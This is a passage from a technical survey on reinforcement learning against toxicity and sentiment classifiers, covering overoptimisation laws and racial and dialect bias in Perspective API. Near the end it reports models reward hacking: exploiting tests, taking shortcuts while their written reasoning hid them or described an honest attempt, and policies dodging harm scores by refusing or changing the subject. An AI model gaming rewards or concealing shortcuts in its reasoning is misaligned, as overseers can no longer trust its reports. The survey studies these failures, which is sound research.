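A model can also supply its own corrections. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) has the model list words that tend to signal toxicity in its own output. When the model writes one of these words, it checks the sentence and rewrites it if it is toxic. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrites. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, the share of toxic responses fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper used Perspective to measure these results but not to train the models. Perplexity rose from 1.9 to 4.4 for the larger model and fell slightly for the smaller one.

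In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) train models to suppress the internal signs of toxicity, which DPO largely leaves in place. They find a toxic direction in each of nine layers and train the model so that toxic text no longer activates these directions. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These reductions are smaller than many of the others, but they were measured by a separate classifier on the challenging prompts.

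### When PPO is worth the trouble

If a scorer is available while the model is in use, the simplest option is to discard toxic continuations and generate new ones. On the 10,000 non-toxic prompts, untuned GPT-2 would have to generate only a few per cent more text, and the accepted text would be as fluent as before. On prompts where 60% of continuations are toxic, it would need 2.5 attempts on average. This method hardly works at very low temperatures, because each attempt produces nearly the same text.

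| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work per continuation | Role of the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prompts, long training | None | Scores every training sample |
| Quark | Prompts, long training | None | Ranks every training sample |
| DPO | Pairs, shorter training | None | Labels the pairs once |
| GeDi, DExperts | Labelled text, small guides | 2 to 4 times as slow | None |
| TIDE | Brief tuning of settings | Up to 9 seconds | Scores every attempt |
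| Discard and retry | Nothing | Extra attempts | Scores every continuation |

Training the model itself saves computing time when it will write a lot. Quark took about 100 GPU-hours to train. The two large DExperts guides took about 16, but they add 0.24 seconds to each continuation. On similar graphics cards, Quark would use less total GPU time after about 1.3 million continuations.

Methods that call the scorer during use also need it to stay available, and Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. A policy trained with PPO, Quark or DPO would still work after that, but it would retain any errors it learned from the scorer.

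For a small model with a ready-made sentiment classifier, DPO is a sensible first choice because it is simpler than PPO and did better in the one direct test on movie reviews. PPO, or the simpler RLOO, makes more sense when the original model rarely writes anything good enough to be the preferred text in a pair. Both methods draw new samples from the policy during training, so it can build on its own improvements in a way that a fixed set of pairs doesn't allow.

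## When the reward rises and the text gets worse

A rising reward curve means only that the policy is producing text that the reward model scores higher. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the quality people want, and a policy can raise it without improving the text. This happens in four main ways, some of which are much easier to see in the training logs than others.

| Failure | KL divergence | Other logs | The text |
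|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to stock phrases | Can stay moderate | Variety falls and rewards become nearly equal | The same wording after different prompts |
| Gibberish | Far above any usual target | Perplexity rises sharply | No sentences |
| Fluent text that misses the purpose | Normal | Normal | Praise that ignores the prompt, bland filler or a new subject |
| Wrongly specified reward | Normal | Normal | Good prose of the wrong kind |

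The KL divergence may not reveal a collapse, because a policy can repeat one sentence without drifting far from the reference model. A target of 10 nats allows the policy to answer a prompt with the same sentence every time, as long as the reference model has at least a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing that sentence. Counting distinct n-grams across many prompts is a more reliable way to detect this.

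### What the policy writes without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on the Amazon classifier's log odds with no KL penalty. They print two continuations for each of three prompts: a woman thinking about someone she loves, a quarrel over clothes, and a man who may have been on an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward curve alone would not reveal this failure, because the policy's average score was about 8, which corresponds to a classifier probability of 99.97% that the text is positive.

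A second policy also had no KL penalty but earned a bonus for entropy, meaning unpredictable output. Its entropy target was 30 nats, equivalent to a random choice among about ten trillion equally likely texts. This policy stopped repeating itself exactly, but it still produced gibberish by reshuffling a few words and phrases, including "Love this ride", "instantly", "tightly" and the name Liam. It also scored about 8. Since the bonus removed only the exact repetition, it helps to treat repetition and gibberish as separate problems.

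Logging the KL would have revealed the problem with both policies. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary adds about 10.8 nats to the KL, so a policy that always produced the same 24 random tokens would have a KL of about 260 nats. The repeated words in these samples are somewhat more predictable than random tokens, but the KL was probably still many times the usual 10 nats. At β = 0.1, a KL of 260 nats would subtract 26 from a reward of 8. Even a weak penalty is therefore enough to rule out this kind of text, although it may not preserve variety.

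A reward for low toxicity makes it even easier for nonsense to score well. The sentiment classifier gave high scores only to text with some sign of enthusiasm, but a toxicity classifier can give a nearly perfect score to any text in which it detects no abuse.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with GPT-2 Large in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. Like Quark, their method, ALT, trains the model on its own tagged samples, but ALT's tags are ordinary words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They report that a KL term was important for avoiding a policy that had low toxicity but wrote only gibberish. They give no figures for this, so it isn't clear how quickly the text degraded or how low the toxicity score went.

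ALT uses a forward KL term, KL(ρ‖π), while PPO's penalty uses reverse KL. In their summarisation and dialogue experiments, Abadal Lloret and colleagues dropped the term without making the text less fluent. They suggest that those models needed it less because they had already received ordinary training on a well-defined task, while the toxicity run started from plain GPT-2. This can't be the full explanation, because Lu and colleagues removed the KL term from Quark, which also started from plain GPT-2 Large, and fluency barely changed.

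With the KL term, ALT had an average maximum toxicity of 0.082 and a perplexity of 12.3. The paper describes this as 62% less toxic than PPO, but PPO's figure comes from an older version of Perspective API. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested the published Quark model with the version available in late 2023, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 with no further training. ALT's score is 45% lower than Quark's updated score.

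### Fluent text that misses the purpose

The KL penalty offers little protection when the policy finds ordinary English that scores well but doesn't fit the prompt. In one prompt from the 2019 paper, a character called Quinn complains that someone has no backbone, then brings up a story about a local politician, Paul Gibson. In one continuation by the classifier-trained model, the speaker is "really impressed with how he handled the board". In another, he is "a real hero" twice in two short sentences. A third starts with a man who "just sat around and watched" and then continues, "I love that story."

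The model trained on human choices has much the same fault. In its continuations, Gibson has a great smile, a good sense of humour and a great family, and in one he is "a really cute guy". Labellers preferred this model in 77% of comparisons, but neither reward measured whether the praise suited the scene. The KL penalty didn't keep the praise relevant either, because compliments are common enough in novels that adding them raises the penalty only slightly.

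In dialogue, a policy can also lower its harm score by saying less. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model with SteerLM, a method that tags each answer with numbers for harm and helpfulness. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the judgements. The model became less harmful, but partly by refusing to answer or by answering a different question. The share of helpful answers didn't rise, so counting only harmful answers would have made the training look like a success.

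ALT avoided this outcome with the same judge by using verbal tags in place of numbers. It halved the number of harmful answers and raised the number that were both harmless and very helpful by 49%. The comparison also shows that the problem can be detected with a measure on which a bland or irrelevant answer would score poorly.

### The sign-flip bug

While working on the 2019 paper, OpenAI's team reorganised some code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. The formula for the penalised reward explains why. With everything reversed, training maximises

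−r(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

The second term now rewards the policy for drifting from the reference model. In the notation used earlier, the average of this expression is β KL(π‖π*) − β log Z(x), so training drives the policy as far as possible from the normal target π*. The easiest way for the policy to do this is to write strings that have almost zero probability under the reference model.

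But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper doesn't give the arithmetic, but its description fits two reversals that cancel out:

−[r(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] = −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

The penalty now works as intended and only the score is upside down. Putting −r in place of r in the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(−r(x, y)/β).

The factor ρ keeps the text fluent, while the exponential favours the texts with the lowest rewards, so the model produces well-written text that scores very badly. At β = 1, the exponential gives a text 7.4 times as much weight as one that scores 2 points higher.

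The labelling instructions classed sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so the reward model learned to score explicit text very low, probably below scenes of grief or danger.

Suppose explicit text scores −3 and ordinary sad text scores −1, and the reference model writes sad text a thousand times as often. At β = 0.2, the negated reward raises the odds of explicit text over sad text by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the best policy would write explicit text 22 times as often. The reference model had trained on thousands of novels, so it could presumably write explicit scenes fluently. Ziegler and colleagues report that the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the prompt.

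The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line. This implies that labellers were seeing the text during training and had no way to stop it. If the program was also retraining the reward model on their choices, as it did in the team's online runs, honest labelling would have made matters worse by teaching the reward model to recognise explicit text more reliably, since the policy was maximising the opposite of that model's score.

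Most automatic checks would have missed this. The KL divergence and perplexity could both look normal, and if the program logged the reward with the wrong sign, the curve would have risen as usual. A short test before training is more useful. It runs a few texts through the complete reward calculation and confirms that "fun to watch" gets a higher reward than "bad", and that a text's reward falls as the policy's probability for it rises above the reference model's. The FLAN-T5 exercise, which sometimes rewarded the "hate" logit, would have failed a similar test.

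### The measured law of overoptimisation

Even with a correctly specified reward, training can go on too long. Overoptimisation means training on a proxy reward past the point where the desired quality stops improving. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring it with human judges would take a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people:

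1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to written instructions. It produced 100,000 comparisons, with 10% held back for testing.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those comparisons.
3. A GPT-3-style policy with 1.2 billion parameters trained with PPO on a proxy's score. Most runs had no KL penalty.
4. The gold model scored the policy's answers at each stage but had no influence on training.

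They also tested best-of-N, with the proxy choosing the answers. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain is

d (a − b d) for best-of-N, and

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

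Dividing each formula by its peak value removes both constants, so its curve has the same shape for every reward model. The table shows the share of the best possible gain that remains if training stops at the wrong KL.

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
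| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Below zero |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain, but going far past the peak can cancel all of it. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at very small KL values, because its slope at zero is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

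Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a was about the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

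Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. When training raises the proxy score by 1 point, true quality rises on average by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, this comes to 0.8 points. Noise makes progress slower than it looks, but true quality still goes up. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that held for every length it saw, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. "These These These" is an extreme case, since no Amazon review reads like that.

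More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whether a KL penalty had limited the drift or training had stopped at that point. At the same KL, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. A better trade-off between reward and KL in the logs is therefore not evidence of better text. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the settings. The penalty is still useful because it keeps limiting drift in a long run that no one is watching.

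### What later work confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. Judges tend to favour long answers, so a common remedy is to correct for length. This changed the balance between KL and win rate but didn't stop overoptimisation, and it may have made it worse.

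Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address a question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how far a policy can safely drift given the amount of data behind its reward. In their model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL of K is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that would suit a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. First, moving K nats from a policy that is independent of the reward can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

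The safe KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data raises it by about 2.3 nats. If p is 1, the safe KL is 9.2 nats for 5,000 comparisons and 10.6 for 20,000, an increase that would raise the maximum gain by 7%. These numbers are close to those in the 2019 sentiment experiment, where the target was 10 nats and 20,000 choices worked barely better than 5,000. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model generalises, and each of the 2019 labels was a choice among four texts.

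Aouad and colleagues also tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation and still held when they added noise to the preferences. The tests used best-of-N and a method that reweights the policy's probabilities, so they support the law for those methods more directly than for PPO.

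### How far the law applies to a ready-made classifier

The general shape probably carries over to sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but the constants don't. Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained on answers from the same kind of policy that was later optimised against them. A movie-review classifier is trained on complete reviews written by people but then scores fragments generated by GPT-2, so from the start its inputs are partly outside the range of its training data. Its size is another reason for caution, since DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, near the lower end of the range that Gao and colleagues tested, where overoptimisation set in sooner.

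KL values also don't transfer between tasks. An answer to an instruction can be hundreds of tokens long, while a review fragment may have ten, so the same number of nats allows much more change per token in the fragment. Putting the number of labelled reviews into the formula from Aouad and colleagues won't give a safe KL either, because those labels describe other texts and aren't comparisons.

Of the sentiment experiments, the 2019 test with a mock labeller is closest to the gold-and-proxy design. It used the Amazon classifier as the gold standard. With enough of the labeller's choices to learn from, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the true score at a target distance of 8 nats, so overoptimisation was mild at that distance. But the test only measures how well one model can imitate a classifier, and it is less certain how well that classifier represents what readers want.

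The law doesn't cover the second gap, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their gold model is correct by definition, but real labels can differ from what people intended. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in summarisation, where their policies copied 71% of summary sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news, but liked them less than a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

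The copied summaries were more often accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model with ordinary training. But they suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A gold model trained on those labels would also favour copying, so its score might never start to fall, however much the summaries copied.

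### Which remedies help

Stopping at a chosen KL is the easiest remedy, and the choice needn't be exact because the curve is flat near its peak. With a ready-made classifier, one has to measure where the peak is. One could save copies of the policy at 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats and have people compare each with the untuned model. With 200 comparisons per copy, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. This is too coarse to separate two copies near the peak, but those hardly differ in quality. A KL limit doesn't fix a reversed sign and does little to prevent fluent praise that ignores the prompt.

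A second scorer not used in training gives an earlier warning, because its score may level off or fall while the reward still rises. It needs different training data, and preferably a different design, or it will make the same mistakes as the first. A second sentiment classifier would probably also give a high score to irrelevant praise, such as a mention of Paul Gibson's great smile, so it makes sense to measure relevance as well. Using the second scorer to choose among a few saved policies is far less likely to exploit its errors than training on millions of its scores, but the final evaluation should still use a different measure.

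Another option is to score each text with an ensemble of reward models. The reward can be the lowest score, or it can include a penalty when the scores differ. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste, Eisenstein and others in which ensembles reduced the effects of overoptimisation. This works only where the models make different errors. Five copies of DistilBERT trained on the same reviews might all give "Love this ride" a high score. For toxicity, combining a hate-speech classifier with one for general rudeness would probably help more, and classifiers this small add little computation.

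Fresh labels correct the reward model on the text that the policy now writes. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the formula for reinforcement learning adds up to

d (a − b log d + b log k).

At the distance that is best for a single round, a second round would add 69% to the gain. This figure is optimistic because Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. In the 2019 experiments, labellers preferred policies trained with fresh labels in about 65% of summarisation comparisons, but fresh labels made no difference for sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting labels in batches between training runs, because continuous collection complicated the software and made careless labelling hard to catch. To do the same with a ready-made classifier, someone would have to label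 text the policy generates and retrain the classifier on it.

Penalising a symptom that appears in the samples, such as exclamation marks or a particular insult, can hide the problem without fixing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking, or earning reward through shortcuts without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them at about the same rate. A KL penalty may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent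 Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with one still learned to exploit their tests, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A toxicity penalty could likewise teach a policy to avoid the words that a classifier recognises while remaining just as hostile.

Reading samples is the only one of these remedies that can catch all four failures, and it takes little time. In the sign-flip run, a single page would have been enough. If 5% of continuations are broken, a random set of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Comparing several continuations of the same prompt reveals a collapse, and the highest-scoring texts in a batch are the most likely to exploit the classifier. It also helps to include a few ordinary prompts, since a run on toxic prompts doesn't measure drift elsewhere. Someone with the authority to stop the run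 has to read the samples while it is still going.

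## What toxicity classifiers get wrong, and who bears the error

A model tuned for low toxicity learns to avoid whatever its classifier scores as toxic, even when the score is wrong. Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions minority groups or uses a minority dialect, so tuning can make a model worse for the people most often targeted by abuse.

The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit has run free of charge since 2017. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 18 criticised it, and 140 relied on it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

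### What a Perspective score measures

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. "That was a damn good film" might therefore be marked toxic for rudeness, though hardly anyone would leave over it. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful, because in a 2025 experiment that the review cites, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

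The service scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. An insult therefore gets the same score between friends as between strangers, and a text that quotes a slur to condemn it may score as badly as one that uses it. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that a text is toxic, but Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. If that worked perfectly, the odds that a text is toxic are

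s / (1 − s) × t / (1 − t),

where s is the score and t is the share of toxic text in the material at hand. When 3% of continuations are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a 22% chance, and a score of 0.5, the usual threshold in research, means a 3% chance. This error does no harm to a reward based on log odds, because it adds the same constant for every text. But it does distort any count of texts above a threshold.

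### Misses and false alarms

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares Perspective and four other commercial services on four collections of text, each half toxic and half harmless. These are Perspective's error rates.

| Collection | Kind of text | Harmless text flagged | Toxic text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, open abuse | 3% | 21% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, open abuse | 42% | 21% |
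| SBIC | Real posts, implied abuse | 22% | 55% |
| ToxiGen | Mostly machine-written, implied abuse | 1% | 75% |

Perspective does best on Civil Comments, the source of a large dataset that Jigsaw published for building toxicity classifiers. The 75% for ToxiGen overstates its weakness on implied abuse, because much of that figure comes from the threshold. Given one toxic and one harmless ToxiGen text, Perspective gives the toxic one the higher score 83% of the time. A reward depends on such differences rather than on a threshold, so it would still carry some information. Even so, a policy could often improve its score by replacing open insults with implied ones.

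The services tended to flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people too often. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two causes of such errors. Much abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in the training data's toxic comments. Labellers who don't know African American English also often mistake it for rudeness.

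*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) sums up the evidence for the second cause. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Labellers who were told a tweet's likely dialect called it offensive significantly less often. In a 2022 follow-up, labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier that learns from such labels can flag Black people's writing for its dialect and also miss abuse directed at them.

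### Scores that changed without notice

Perspective's scores changed because Jigsaw retrained the model, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Gehman and colleagues had originally put 25,000 sentences in the top quarter of the scale, but only about 5,200 scored that high in the rescoring.

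HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 language models on 1,000 of these prompts and kept each model's scores from when it joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations, the share of toxic ones changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Since such a small difference moved a model 12 places, the ranking was probably never very informative in that range.

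The drift makes new methods look better than they should when researchers compare them with older published scores, as Abadal Lloret and colleagues did with ALT and PPO. The average maximum toxicity score of one method, UDDIA, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months, although its text had not changed. No single correction factor would fix this, because scores for different methods moved by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison and publishing the continuations with the scoring date so that others can rescore them.

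### One tool as filter, reward and grader

Researchers can use Perspective at every stage of a detoxification experiment. Developers have used it to remove toxic documents from pretraining text, Gehman and colleagues used it to select their prompts, and in the Quark experiments it supplied both the reward and the test score. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because the final test can't reveal an error that the same tool made earlier.

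Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly rates "she and her wife got married in June" as toxic. Filtering the training data with it removes such sentences, and using it as the reward makes the policy less likely to write them. If the same classifier is then used for evaluation, measured toxicity falls, and a model that still wrote about same-sex couples would score worse.

Using a second classifier may not remove the circularity, because many classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw published. Human ratings are a better check. Hartmann and colleagues argue from published cases that the circularity exists, but they don't measure how much it inflates results.

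### How a false alarm becomes an avoided subject

During training, a false alarm lowers the reward just as real abuse does, so the policy writes less text of that kind. Suppose 2% of the reference model's continuations mention gay people, all of them harmlessly, and the mention lowers the reward by 0.3. At β = 0.2, the best policy divides their weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so only about 0.5% of its continuations mention gay people.

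The usual logs would not show this. If the policy dropped the subject completely and changed nothing else, the KL divergence would be only −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats, while typical targets are 6 to 10 nats. The policy's remaining text would be as fluent as before.

Xu and colleagues measured this kind of damage in GPT-2 Medium under four detoxification methods: further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), PPLM, GeDi, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. They compared the model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. They also measured it on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention minority groups. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mention minorities.

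Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and white-aligned English. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high with untuned GPT-2, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at an extreme strength. Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations by the detoxified models with those by plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found all the detoxified models less toxic but worse at staying on topic, especially after prompts in African American English. When judging topicality, they preferred GeDi half as often after those prompts as after white-aligned ones. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the perplexity results show the same pattern.

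None of the four methods uses reinforcement learning. But Xu and colleagues trace the damage to biased labels, which would affect a reward classifier in the same way. PPO would therefore likely cause similar damage, though the amount could differ. They also expect this damage from sentiment tuning, because sentiment datasets contain racial bias too.

Reward models for chat assistants provide some evidence closer to reinforcement learning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of answers, into African American Language, their term for the dialect. After translation, all 17 reward models tested agreed less often with the recorded preferences, by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But the translations may have sounded unnatural. On 2,365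 pairs of texts with human translations, six models scored the mainstream version higher, while nine scored the African American version significantly higher. So the bias may be less general than the first result suggests.

### Where people and Perspective disagree

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked automatic toxicity scores against human ratings and measured what models lost when they were detoxified. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then trained others on the same text after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and a method that filtered the model's output with a separate classifier, allowing up to four attempts per prompt.

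Combining the methods reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as scored by Perspective, from 87% to 8% after toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% after non-toxic ones. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average ratings fell broadly in line with Perspective's, so much of the improvement was real.

After strong detoxification, human raters found most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 harmless. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

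The calibration formula may explain why this happens. If 10% of a model's continuations are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a 50% chance of toxicity. If detoxification brings the share down to 0.5%, the same score means a 4% chance. The chance falls because little real abuse is left, not because the classifier has become worse. Further training against the score then mostly removes harmless text, including text about minorities.

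Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text in general. With the strictest filter, it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50% to 35%. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for text about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets.

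Welbl and colleagues then used the two kinds of tweets as prompts for the original model and the one with the strictest filter. People rated 100 continuations in each setting.

| Measure | Model | African American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: at least one toxic in 25 | Original | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective: at least one toxic in 25 | Filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
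| Average human rating (0 to 1) | Original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating (0 to 1) | Filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave both models' outputs higher toxicity scores after prompts in African American English, but human raters saw no clear difference. Some or all of the gap in Perspective's scores may therefore be classifier error. However, the human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they can't rule out a modest real gap.

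A small increase in loss doesn't prove that a model still writes about the same range of topics. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most −(log ε) / n for a text of n tokens. A filter that rejected every mention of actresses could satisfy this bound and raise the loss only slightly. Counting how often the model still writes about each group is more informative.

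Penalizing minority language is sometimes right. Some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves, and classifiers often flag this use. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't generate reclaimed slurs because it has no identity of its own, although they accept that some applications may need an exception. Their argument covers only what a model writes, and a model still has to interpret these words correctly when people use them.

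### A reward model that also identifies groups

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to remove the bias from the reward before running PPO. They trained one BERT network on six tasks at once, using Jigsaw's labelled comments. Two of the tasks were to decide whether a comment is toxic and to name the kind of toxicity. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation the comment mentions. They hoped that a network trained to recognise "Muslim" as a reference to religion would be less likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

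The reward came only from the toxicity output. The policy was the smallest GPT-2, writing up to 20 tokens. The program adjusted β towards a KL target of 18 nats, or 0.9 nats per token over 20 tokens, which was looser than in the sentiment runs. The baseline was the reward for the text the policy would write if it always picked its most probable token, and this replaced a value head.

The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. The prompts about groups come from BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia.

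| Prompts | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPO with the six-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | 0.700 | 0.454 | 0.040 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.234 | 0.139 | 0.005 |
| Women | 0.525 | 0.298 | 0.022 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.244 | 0.020 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.248 | 0.018 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.208 | 0.018 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.209 | 0.034 |
| Religious groups | 0.453 | 0.304 | 0.020 |

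Toxicity fell a lot for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. Perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. In a run without the KL penalty, the policy repeated fragments such as "cour cour cour".

These results show that PPO lowered Perspective's scores, but not that the six-task reward reduced bias. Faal and colleagues didn't train a second policy with an ordinary toxicity classifier, and such a policy might have produced the same results. They compared the two kinds of classifier only on detecting toxic comments, where the extra tasks raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.77 to 0.89. That comparison isn't broken down by group, so it doesn't show whether harmless mentions of minorities now get fairer scores.

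A model can also get a low toxicity score after a prompt about a group by changing the subject. Three of the five continuations printed in the paper turn to projects, budgets or companies. After "Two Asian girls are talking about", for instance, the policy continues with a film, its studio and "the remaining key players in the project". The paper doesn't measure how often continuations stay on the subject or include human ratings, either of which would have tested this directly. The grader, Perspective, was also related to the reward, since Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the labelled comments.

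The comparison with other methods is also weak. DExperts barely lowered GPT-2's toxicity in this test, although Liu and colleagues had reported a large reduction, which suggests that Faal and colleagues didn't get its best performance. Correcting the reward before training still makes sense. A fair test would train two policies that differ only in the reward and compare them at equal KL.

### What can replace Perspective

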